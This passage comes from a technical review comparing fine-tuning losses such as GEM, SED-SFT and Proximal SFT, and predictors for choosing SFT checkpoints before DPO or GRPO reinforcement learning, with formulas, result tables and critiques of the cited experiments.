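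At $\tau = 1$, $q$ equals the model's own distribution, the first term has zero gradient, and GEM becomes ordinary SFT. A lower $\tau$ makes $q$ more peaked. With $\tau = 0.7$, the logit changes in the four-token example become −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06, so the leading competitor's logit falls more and the rarest token's falls less. As $\tau$ approaches zero, only the leading competitor's logit falls, and training on an example token stops once it becomes the most likely one.

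For any $\tau$ above zero, however, the loss on a single example is still lowest at a probability of 1, so GEM slows the concentration of probability without changing where it ends. Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that the GEM loss is equivalent to ordinary SFT with a temperature adjustment.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with $\tau = 0.7$. Entropy was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with ordinary SFT. They then sampled 32 answers to each AlpacaEval question and used a reward model to select the best. The win rate against GPT-4's answers was 50.4% for GEM and 47.3% for ordinary SFT, though single answers from the two models were about equally good (24.9% and 24.5%). On HumanEval, pass@100 was 82.5% with GEM and 75.5% with ordinary SFT, and single-attempt results were again almost the same.

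The chat result is relevant to RLHF because it suggests that sampling from a GEM-trained model can find higher-reward answers. It is weaker evidence that the answers are better, since the same reward model chose them and determined the win rate. Temperature could also explain some of the gain. Li and colleagues sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6, but if GEM only rescales the model's confidence, ordinary SFT sampled at about 0.86 should do just as well.

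The benefit is less consistent in mathematics. Li and colleagues found that GEM raised the chance of solving a GSM8K problem within 16 attempts from 88.8% to 91.1%. When Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned three specialized math models, GEM lowered pass@k on GSM8K by 3.6 to 6 points but raised it on MinervaMath, a harder test, by 1.1 to 4 points.

Li and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. In a blog post, first author Ziniu Li argues that GEM should help with it because a pretrained model explores by sampling from what it has already learned.

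### SED-SFT

Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, argue that GEM encourages variety in the wrong places. Many tokens in a math solution have only one sensible value, and an alternative there is just an error. Their loss for each token is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SED}} = -\log p + \lambda M\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of the example token, $\lambda$ is 1, and $M$ is either 0 or 1. To set $M$, they add up the probabilities of the model's two most likely tokens. In their best configuration, $M$ is 1 at roughly the 30% of positions where this total is lowest, which are the positions where the model sees several plausible continuations. They call the extra term entropy regularization, but it is really a quadratic pull toward 0.5, the point at which a choice between two options is most uncertain.

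With $\lambda = 1$, the ordinary SFT term always outweighs the pull, so the loss is still lowest at $p = 1$. The table shows the upward push on the example token's logit with two possible tokens and $M = 1$.

| Probability of the example token | Ordinary SFT | GEM, $\tau = 0.7$ | SED-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0014 | 0.0003 |

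GEM and SED-SFT are derived differently but have nearly the same effect on such a token. Both raise its probability a little more strongly than ordinary SFT does while the token is unlikely, and much more weakly once the model is confident. The main practical difference is that SED-SFT does this only at selected positions.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 20,000 examples, then trained each with GRPO on 2,069 math problems. The table gives average scores on eight math benchmarks. It includes DFT, the loss that produced strong checkpoints but small later gains in *PriFT*.

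| SFT loss | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after SFT | Llama, after GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, after SFT | Qwen, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.25 | 35.65 | 43.33 | 56.00 |
| GEM | 20.58 | 32.66 | 40.89 | 55.46 |
| DFT | 25.43 | 30.95 | 54.24 | 55.36 |
| SED-SFT without selection | 21.48 | 35.10 | 42.24 | 56.60 |
| SED-SFT | 22.04 | 37.71 | 42.29 | 57.20 |

SED-SFT started slightly below ordinary SFT on both models but finished 2.06 points higher on Llama and 1.20 points higher on Qwen. On Llama, applying the pull toward diversity at every position, rather than only at selected ones, gave a worse result than ordinary SFT.

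These gains depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks and settings. Two of the eight benchmarks account for more than 60% of the improvement on Llama. Chen and colleagues also tried five other settings for selecting positions on that model. Two scored below ordinary SFT, two beat it by less than 0.1 points, and one beat it by 1.2 points. The headline figure comes from the setting that scored best on these same benchmarks, so it probably overstates the gain a developer should expect. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so the test may partly measure how well each loss preserves that training.

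### Proximal SFT

Proximal SFT borrows its safeguard from PPO, which limits how far the model can move in one round of updates. Let $r_\theta$ be the current probability of the example token divided by its probability in a recent snapshot of the model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r_\theta,\; 1+\epsilon\right)\right]$$

which is PPO's clipped objective when every example token has the same positive advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.28$, a token that had a probability of 0.10 in the snapshot stops receiving gradient once it passes 0.128. Zhu and colleagues usually replace the snapshot every eight updates, after which the token can rise again. Replacing the snapshot is essential. Without it, the score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, reached only 13.0%, compared with 19.4% when they did replace it and 11.3% before training.

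The limit most often stopped updates to words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark a change of direction in long reasoning. The model still learned these words, but gradually, and entropy declined smoothly instead of dropping after each epoch.

Zhu and colleagues then trained both kinds of checkpoint with 100 steps of reinforcement learning on math problems. The models that were trained with Proximal SFT kept higher entropy throughout. They started with lower math scores but improved faster and finished higher.

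| Model and SFT method | Math, before RL | Math, after RL | Other tests, before RL | Other tests, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary | 48.0 | 52.4 | 57.9 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proximal | 47.0 | 53.3 | 61.3 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ordinary | 36.8 | 40.5 | 50.5 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, proximal | 35.9 | 41.8 | 59.3 | 62.0 |

The advantage in mathematics is about one point, similar to SED-SFT's. The larger advantage on other tests has little to do with exploration. On Llama, it was 8.8 points both before and after reinforcement learning, and about two-thirds of the final gap on each model comes from IFEval, the instruction-following test. Ordinary SFT on math had damaged the original models' ability to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning on math didn't repair it.

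### The DPO experiment

Zhu and colleagues also tested Proximal SFT before DPO. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-4B on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, then ran one epoch of DPO with β = 0.01. Another Qwen model judged the results.

| SFT method | Epochs of SFT | AlpacaEval 2, before DPO | AlpacaEval 2, after DPO | Arena-Hard, before DPO | Arena-Hard, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
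| Ordinary | 5 | 12.2% | 17.0% | 17.9% | 26.5% |
| Proximal | 10 | 12.0% | 19.3% | 17.4% | 30.2% |
| Proximal | 5 | 11.8% | 23.3% | 11.4% | 36.4% |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. The five-epoch proximal model was clearly the weakest on Arena-Hard after SFT but finished almost ten points ahead of the ordinary model. This reversal in final quality is much larger than the one in the math experiments.

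The ten-epoch model better shows the effect of the loss itself. It started almost level with the ordinary model and finished 2.3 points ahead on AlpacaEval and 3.7 on Arena-Hard. Halving the length of Proximal SFT added another 4.0 and 6.2 points, respectively. Training less therefore helped more than changing the loss, at least on these benchmarks.

The comparison doesn't include an ordinary SFT model with less training, which might have caught up too. Five epochs is long for a dataset of this size, and *Zephyr* had its best results after one. The ordinary model's learning rate was also 20 times that of Proximal SFT, although Proximal SFT made eight times as many updates per batch of data. Wang and colleagues found that lowering the SFT learning rate alone can improve results after DPO.

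The gain may occur because the squeezing effect does less harm to a less peaked model. Zhu and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a model already biased toward the chosen responses can learn less from the comparisons. Better exploration can't explain the gain, because offline DPO doesn't sample from the model.

### Is diversity responsible for the gains?

Extra diversity after SFT doesn't guarantee a better final model. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GEM's answers to AIME problems overlapped less than those from ordinary SFT (Self-BLEU of 38.5 versus 43.1). But after reinforcement learning, the Llama model trained with GEM scored three points lower than the one trained with ordinary SFT. Its lower starting score doesn't explain the whole gap, because it also improved less during reinforcement learning.

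Very low diversity does seem to be a problem. DFT produced the most repetitive answers, with a Self-BLEU of 51.3, and gained only 5.5 points from reinforcement learning on Llama, compared with 13.4 for ordinary SFT. *POPE* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on hard math problems, reports a similar result. Its SFT examples began with a short piece of a known solution and continued with correct reasoning sampled from the model. Although the model had written most of this data itself, training on it caused a lasting drop in entropy, and the model then solved fewer hard problems than with the paper's own method, which skips SFT.

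Staying closer to the starting model could explain many of the same results. GEM left the parameters closer to the pretrained model than ordinary SFT did, and scores on six general tests fell by an average of 0.3 points instead of 1.5. Proximal SFT limits movement by design. When Zhu and colleagues cut the learning rate of ordinary SFT to a quarter, Qwen's IFEval score rose from 54.4% to 68.9%, closing more than three-quarters of the gap to Proximal SFT's 73.0%. Their comparisons after reinforcement learning used the higher rate. Adding a KL penalty during SFT didn't preserve general abilities in their tests, but they report only one penalty strength.

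*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* proposes a cause other than diversity or distance, namely a mismatch between the SFT data, which other models or people wrote, and the responses the model will later generate itself. Its method, PEAR, corrects for this with importance sampling, reweighting the examples according to how probable they are under the model. After identical reinforcement learning, PEAR raised pass@8 on the 2025 AIME by up to 30 points. This is its best case, so it isn't directly comparable with the average gains from SED-SFT or Proximal SFT, which are much smaller.

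Differences in tuning make all these results harder to interpret. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, DFT scored 11 points above ordinary SFT on Qwen before reinforcement learning. When Zhu and colleagues tried DFT on a Qwen model, its 2024 AIME score fell slightly below that of the untrained model. Because DFT's results vary so much between setups, both DFT and ordinary SFT need testing at several learning rates and training lengths.

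Adjusting the length of SFT may even replace the need for a new loss. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, compared ways of deciding when to stop SFT before reinforcement learning on mathematics. Stopping based on diversity gave better results than choosing a model by its performance. Their own loss, which is also meant to preserve the base model's distribution, improved results further.

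### Better data instead of a new loss

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that ordinary SFT works well with the right data. They studied an arithmetic card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After ordinary SFT on correct moves, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of Sokoban puzzles like those in training, but it solved none when the instructions renamed the moves from "up" and "down" to letters or numbers.

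To find out why, Lin and colleagues gave the model the new instructions but scored its answers by the old ones. Success returned to 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore instructions that never changed during training. They then replaced the names of the moves with random words in each example, and separately added worked reasoning. The table shows success rates for Qwen.

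| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as letters | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT with varied instructions | 91% | 92% | 9% |
| SFT with worked reasoning | 100% | 73% | 28% |
| SFT with both | 100% | 97% | 40% |
| Brief SFT, then GRPO | 90% | 76% | 10% |

Varied instructions solved the renaming problem, and worked reasoning helped with harder puzzles. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning on every test except one in the card game, where Llama solved 37% of five-card problems with reinforcement learning and 23% with the best SFT method.

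Lin and colleagues also tried keeping the model close to its starting point by penalizing parameter changes. On Llama, a strong penalty raised success from zero to 67% on puzzles whose moves were renamed as random symbols, but lowered it from 92% to 77% on familiar puzzles. Training on varied instructions gave 85% on the renamed puzzles and 91% on the familiar ones. The penalty partly made up for narrow data, but the model learned the task less well.

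This is a good argument against blaming cross-entropy for every failure of SFT, but a weaker one against diversity-preserving losses, because Lin and colleagues didn't measure output diversity or continue training their SFT models with reinforcement learning or DPO. Their worked reasoning also came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained with reinforcement learning on each task, so SFT was partly copying the results of reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept all the correct ones, so the model had several good answers to imitate for many prompts. The survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues showed that ordinary SFT can preserve variety when the data contains it. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports that choosing more varied reasoning examples for SFT also improves generalization after reinforcement learning.

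## Can the best starting checkpoint be identified before preference optimization is run?

The SFT checkpoint with the lowest validation loss (the SFT loss on held-out examples) is often a poor starting point for preference optimization. *Select Before Use* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most direct study of this question for preference optimization, reports this result and proposes choosing the checkpoint with RewardRank, which estimates, without any training, how well a reference model already agrees with the preference objective. On the Zephyr recipe, starting from the selected model raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% relative to baselines.

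A 68% relative gain would raise a win rate from 10% to 16.8%. That is the best case, so a typical gain could be much smaller. Even so, the choice of checkpoint seems to matter about as much as many changes to the training method.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between imitating responses and distinguishing better ones from worse ones. Suppose checkpoint A gives the chosen response in a pair a probability of $e^{-50}$ and the rejected one $e^{-48}$, while checkpoint B gives them $e^{-55}$ and $e^{-60}$. A has the lower loss on the chosen response (50 versus 55), but only B ranks the pair correctly.

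*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measures ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Reference models rarely scored well on common datasets, even though many had probably trained on the chosen responses. Developers can compute ranking accuracy before DPO, but a good chat model doesn't seem to need a high score, since models still had low ranking accuracy after preference training.

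DPO may also be unable to correct a large ranking error in the reference model. At the optimum given earlier, a wrongly ranked pair is reversed only if the difference in reward exceeds β times the gap in log-probability. In one SFT model, the chosen responses in UltraFeedback had log-probabilities 38.6 lower on average than the rejected ones. With β = 0.1, reversing a gap of that size takes a reward difference of 3.86, which corresponds to 98% of labelers preferring the chosen response. Part of such a gap can be due to length, because longer responses usually have lower total probabilities.

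### Does the reference model or the starting point matter more?

Swapping SFT checkpoints in standard DPO changes both the reference model and the starting weights. In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured the gap of 38.6 and also tested the reference model separately. They ran DPO on two SFT models with different reference models and averaged scores on four multiple-choice tests.

| Reference model | Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B |
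|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| The SFT model itself | 68.9 | 68.4 |
| SOLAR-0-70B, a much larger model | 67.9 | 68.9 |
| Intel-7B-DPO, already trained on preferences | 70.1 | 69.7 |

The preference-trained reference scored 1.3 points higher than the SFT model in both cases, while the larger model improved the score in one case and lowered it in the other. A generally stronger model is therefore not always a better reference. These tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they are weak evidence of the quality of the responses a model generates.

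The sDPO method splits the preference data into parts and trains on them in turn. Each round uses the previous round's model as both reference and starting point, so the method doesn't separate the two roles. An 11-billion-parameter model averaged 74.3 with sDPO and 72.7 with ordinary DPO, and about 70% of that gain came from TruthfulQA. The gain depended on training on the easier dataset first. With a random split, the score was 72.6 even though the reference still changed between rounds, so a more recent reference can't explain the improvement by itself.

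In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) provide a better test of the reference model's role. They first train the SFT model with DPO or SimPO, then return to the original SFT weights and run DPO on the same pairs, with the trained model as the reference. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| SFT model | DPO | Pre-DPO, DPO-trained reference | SimPO | Pre-DPO, SimPO-trained reference |
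|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base with SFT | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base with SFT | 24.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.6% |

The average gain was 2.5 points. Extra training doesn't explain this gain, at least on the two Llama models, where a second epoch of ordinary DPO gave 11.0% and 35.2%.

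Pan and colleagues explain the gain through the weight that DPO gives to each pair:

$$\lambda = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

When the model and the reference start out identical, every pair has a weight of 0.5. With a reference trained in an earlier run, the initial weights depend on how that run changed each pair's log-probability gap. At β = 0.05, a pair starts with a weight of 0.88 if the gap moved by 40 in favor of the chosen response, and 0.27 if it moved by 20 in favor of the rejected one. The new run therefore concentrates on pairs that the model was able to learn in the earlier run.

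Pan and colleagues retuned β as well as changing the reference, which complicates the comparison. For the Qwen base model, the best β was 0.005 for DPO and 0.2 for Pre-DPO. If the earlier run had reached its exact optimum, the new optimum would be

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/0.005}\,e^{r(y)/0.2} \;=\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{205\,r(y)}$$

compared with $e^{200\,r(y)}$ before. The two optima are almost the same, so the gain on that model probably comes from how the weights guide a short training run. For Llama Instruct, both values were 0.05. The combined optimum then matches ordinary DPO at β = 0.025, a value their search skipped, so a finer search might have found some of the same improvement.

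The two papers also differ on reference models that have already seen the preference data. Kim and colleagues warn that such a model may have overfitted. But Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback in half and found that, when the policy was trained on one half, a reference trained on the same half gave a win rate of 13.9%, compared with 12.9% for a reference trained on the other half. When the policy was trained on the second half, the win rates were 14.1% and 13.8%, and ordinary DPO already reached 13.9%. Using a reference trained on the same data did no harm in this experiment, but the benefit was inconsistent.

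Together, these experiments show that the best reference doesn't have to be the best starting point. Neither paper tests several SFT checkpoints as starting points while keeping the reference fixed, which would isolate the value of the starting weights. The earlier results with SimPO, which has no reference model, suggest that those weights matter too.

### Predicting results with verifiable rewards

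*Quagmires*, by Kang and colleagues, reports the largest comparison of predictors. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct and the base version of Qwen3 4B on worked math solutions, and tested the resulting models on seven math benchmarks. All the reinforcement learning used GRPO with verifiable rewards. One run took up to five days on eight GPUs, or 960 GPU hours, and they did at least four runs for each SFT recipe. Ruling out a single bad recipe before reinforcement learning could save thousands of GPU hours.

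They found two common ways to raise the SFT score without improving the final model. One is to repeat the same examples too often. Mistral's SFT score kept rising for four epochs, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. Training for eight epochs instead of two also gave a higher SFT score but a lower final score. Some repetition helped, since two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

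Training on short solutions raises SFT scores quickly because they are closer to what the model already writes, but it led to lower final scores than training on randomly chosen solutions. A developer who selects data by its effect on the SFT score would therefore tend to choose the wrong examples.

To find better predictors, Kang and colleagues compared the predicted order of the SFT models with their actual order after reinforcement learning. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. "Same data" models were trained on one dataset with different numbers of examples and epochs. "Different data" models were trained with the same settings on different selections of examples.

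| Predictor | Llama, same data | Mistral, same data | Llama, different data | Mistral, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 after SFT | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 is probably a useful predictor because GRPO mostly turns occasional successes into reliable ones. It was less accurate at predicting the final score itself, explaining 57% of the variation among Mistral models trained on the same data, compared with 79% for validation loss and 29% for pass@1. Each of these comparisons covers only 10 to 17 SFT models, so small differences between pass@64 and validation loss mean little.

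Qwen3 is a serious exception. More SFT examples greatly raised its score after SFT but left its final score unchanged, and more epochs lowered the final score. When Kang and colleagues varied which examples they used, only the longest solutions and an equal mix of the longest and shortest improved the final score. They left Qwen3 out of the correlations because its SFT models had such similar final scores. The strong correlations therefore describe two models whose final scores clearly depended on SFT, and a developer can't know in advance whether a new model will behave like them.

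Kang and colleagues didn't test DPO, which they say needs further study. A result in *From SFT to RL* suggests that their predictors may not carry over to it. In detecting software vulnerabilities, more epochs of SFT consistently improved the results of DPO and a related method, ORPO, while too many epochs limited the gains from GRPO. The best checkpoint thus depended on the next stage, even for the same task. A loss of exploration should matter less to offline DPO than to GRPO.

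### Why validation loss helps in one study and misleads in another

Li and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is often a poor choice, while Kang and colleagues found validation loss highly informative. These results are compatible, partly because the two teams used the loss differently. Kang and colleagues found that a sharp rise in loss was associated with smaller gains from reinforcement learning, and they suggest discarding a model only if another candidate has both a lower loss and a higher score. Under this rule, a checkpoint trained slightly past the point of lowest loss can be kept.

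GRPO on mathematics and preference optimization also reward different things. In mathematics, a sharp rise in validation loss is a sign that the model has become overconfident in memorized solutions, so sampling during GRPO produces fewer alternatives. In preference optimization, the model also needs to separate good responses from slightly worse ones, which validation loss doesn't measure.

The lowest validation loss isn't a reliable guide to quality even right after SFT. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied 60 SFT runs on mathematics. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss scored 0.70 points below the last checkpoint on independent test questions, and 0.96 points below it in 12 runs on commonsense questions. InstructGPT and Zephyr had also benefited from training past the usual signs of overfitting.

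Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on about 300 validation problems avoided the loss but gained almost nothing over keeping the last checkpoint (0.01 points, 95% interval −0.33 to 0.35), even though the best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points. With so few problems, the checkpoint that looks best may have scored well by chance. Chang, Zhang and Wu ran no reinforcement learning or preference optimization, but the same sampling noise would affect any predictor that scores checkpoints on a small set of prompts.

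Validation loss also can't be used to compare models trained on different datasets. Some solutions are inherently harder to predict than others, so a model can have a higher loss because of its data, even if it has learned just as much.

### An entropy test on code models

Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (ICML 2026 workshop), propose a predictor that takes even less compute. They measure the entropy of the next-token distribution at the point where a response would begin, which requires one pass through the model per prompt and no sampled responses.

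They fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 5,000 programming problems for 1.0 to 5.8 epochs. They then trained every checkpoint for the same 400 steps of GRPO, with groups of eight responses and a reward only for programs that passed all the tests. During training, they evaluated the models on 40 HumanEval+ problems with 20 responses per problem. They also ran a larger evaluation before and after training, with 128 responses per problem. The table shows averages over three runs with different random seeds.

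| Model and SFT epochs | Entropy | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@10 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| Qwen, 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| Qwen, 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| Qwen, 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| Qwen, 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.481 | 0.553 |
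| DeepSeek, 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.838 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| DeepSeek, 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.860 | 0.891 | 0.884 |
| DeepSeek, 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.852 | 0.881 | 0.870 |
| DeepSeek, 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.854 | 0.888 | 0.875 |

The Qwen checkpoint with the highest pass@1 before reinforcement learning performed worst afterward. Peak pass@10 fell from 0.806 to 0.481 as SFT got longer. In the final evaluation, the drop was much smaller, from 0.597 to 0.553, and the 1.9-epoch checkpoint did best. GRPO also lowered Qwen's pass@10 at every SFT length in that evaluation.

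The two evaluations are hard to reconcile. In one seed, the 1.0-epoch model scored about 0.78 at the last step in the evaluation during training, and the 5.8-epoch model scored 0.33. The number of responses can't explain such a large discrepancy between the evaluations, because the pass@k estimator gives the same result on average with 20 or 128 responses. Something else must have differed, so the size of the harm is uncertain, although the longest-trained Qwen checkpoint came last in both evaluations.

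### When do most groups provide no signal?

Aphale and Liu explain the failure through the rewards within each GRPO group. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and samples $g$ independent responses, of which $S$ are correct. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean reward in the group is $\bar r = S/g$ and the variance is $\bar r(1-\bar r)$. The expected value of $\bar r$ is $p$, and the expected value of $\bar r^2$ is $p^2 + p(1-p)/g$. Subtracting gives

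$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar r(1-\bar r)\right] = p - p^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{g} = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

A group of $g$ responses provides no signal if all of them are wrong or all of them are right. If each response is correct with probability $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^g + p^g$. Aphale and Liu define their threshold as the value of $p$ below one half at which this probability is 50%. For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.083. At that success rate, half of the groups contain no correct response, and only about two in a billion are entirely correct.

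The expected variance declines gradually around the threshold. At $p = 0.083$, it is still 0.067, compared with a maximum of 0.219 at $p = 0.5$. The threshold is also defined for a single problem, but Aphale and Liu apply it to success rates averaged over problems. If every problem had a success rate of 0.187, 19% of groups would provide no signal. If half of the problems had a rate of 0.374 and the rest had a rate of 0, the average would be the same, but 51% of groups would provide no signal.

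By step 200 of GRPO, pass@1 for the 5.8-epoch Qwen model had fallen to 0.020 in one seed. At that rate, 85% of groups contain no correct response, which helps explain why the model recovered only partly. It doesn't explain the initial fall. All the Qwen checkpoints started above the threshold, and the 5.8-epoch one started with the highest success rate and therefore the highest expected reward variance. Aphale and Liu state in their conference abstract that the threshold classifies both models correctly before any reinforcement learning, but the starting success rates don't support this for Qwen.

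A larger group can also help more than Aphale and Liu suggest. They argue that a collapsed model stays collapsed even with more responses, because doubling the group size only halves the threshold. But at a success rate of 0.020, a group of 64 would contain at least one correct response 73% of the time, compared with 15% for a group of eight. The main obstacle is having to generate eight times as many responses.

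### Is entropy a reliable predictor?

Across the 15 Qwen runs, higher entropy before reinforcement learning went with a higher peak pass@10 (rank correlation 0.69). For pass@1 the correlation was −0.75. Both measures changed with the length of SFT, and peak pass@10 fell steadily as SFT got longer, so the number of epochs alone would have predicted the average order perfectly. The experiment doesn't show that entropy adds information beyond the amount of training.

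Aphale and Liu suggest treating a checkpoint as high risk if its entropy is below 0.18. They calibrated this threshold on the Qwen runs, so it needs testing on other models. The threshold also flags the 1.9-epoch Qwen checkpoint, which they recommend and which finished best. The 0.090 gain in pass@10 they report comes from choosing that checkpoint over the 5.8-epoch one, so it isn't evidence that the entropy test finds the best starting point.

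All four DeepSeek checkpoints had success rates at least four times the threshold, and GRPO improved them all slightly without changing their order by pass@10. The checkpoint with the highest entropy finished last, at 0.841, and the one with the lowest finished second, at 0.875. These differences are small, but they count against the paper's claim that higher entropy reliably indicates a better start.

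Artificially raising entropy with label smoothing, which spreads some of the training target over the whole vocabulary, made GRPO results worse. Aphale and Liu's smoothed 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint had a pass@1 of 0.600 before GRPO, but its peak pass@10 during GRPO was only 0.214, the lowest in the study. They argue that smoothing lowers the success rate by moving probability to useless tokens, but the success rate measured before GRPO more than tripled. Neither entropy nor the variance formula predicted this failure, and adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 didn't fix it.

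Watching a short trial run may work better. Entropy after only ten steps of GRPO correlated with peak pass@10 at 0.82. Aphale and Liu also propose stopping a run if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150, which would save 62.5% of the training steps. The evidence again comes from the Qwen runs, and the method requires starting reinforcement learning on every candidate.

### How the predictors compare

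The table compares the predictors by what each one requires and where researchers have tested it. The correlations come from different models and outcomes, so they can't be used to rank the predictors against each other.

| Predictor | What it needs | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 after SFT | Problems with checkable answers | Low to moderate | Correlations of 0.69 to 0.78 in math, but −0.75 on Qwen code models |
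| Validation loss | Held-out SFT examples from one dataset | Very low | Correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 in math; the minimum often fails for preferences |
| Pass@64 | Problems with checkable answers | High; at least 64 responses per problem | Correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 in math and 0.57 on Qwen code models |
| Entropy before RL | Prompts | Very low | Correlation of 0.69 on Qwen code models; misleading on DeepSeek |
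| Entropy after ten steps of RL | Prompts and a working RL setup | Moderate | Correlation of 0.82 on Qwen code models |
| RewardRank | A candidate reference model and the preference objective | No training | Gains of up to 67.6% in win rate on the Zephyr recipe |

Pass@64 has the best record with verifiable rewards, but it isn't always reliable. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* reports that pass@k at large $k$ didn't always correctly rank checkpoints trained with different SFT losses. For Qwen3 1.7B, the loss with the best scores after SFT led to the worst result after reinforcement learning. Pass@64 may work best when the candidates differ in their data or number of epochs but use the same loss.

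Success also depends on whether reinforcement learning stays stable. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, a 2026 paper, recommends choosing a checkpoint by both pass@k and response length. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning eventually collapsed when it started from the epoch-1 or epoch-16 checkpoint. The epoch-16 checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the epoch-8 checkpoint, but also about five times the mismatch between the token probabilities computed during sampling and those computed during training. This mismatch can destabilize reinforcement learning, and accuracy scores don't measure it.

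For some tasks, the exact checkpoint may hardly matter once the model has learned the format. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) finds no statistically significant correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO. GRPO reached a final accuracy of 69.3% after SFT on just eight corrupted examples, which taught only the form of the reasoning, compared with 35.0% without SFT. The lack of a significant correlation doesn't prove there is no relationship, but it suggests checking whether a model attempts the task properly before putting much effort into finer comparisons.

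### A possible counterpart of pass@k for preferences

Pass@k needs answers that are either right or wrong, but it has a natural extension to reward-model scores. With rewards of 0 and 1, the best of $k$ responses has a reward of 1 whenever at least one is correct. Pass@k is therefore the average best-of-$k$ reward. For continuous scores, a developer could sample $n$ responses, sort their rewards from lowest to highest as $r_{(1)},\dots,r_{(n)}$, and compute

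$$\text{best-of-}k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} r_{(i)}\,\binom{i-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Each fraction is the chance that response $i$ has the highest reward among $k$ responses picked from the $n$. With rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, the mean is 0.75 and the best-of-two reward is about 1.08. If each reward is either 0 or 1, the formula becomes the standard pass@k estimator.

The mathematics suggests that best-of-N results could help choose a checkpoint for RLHF or online DPO, but none of the studies here tests this. The earlier three-response example supports the idea, because best-of-four sampling correctly favored the broad SFT model even though the narrow one had the higher mean reward. In the GEM experiment, one checkpoint also had better best-of-32 results and nearly the same single-answer quality, but it was not then trained with RLHF.

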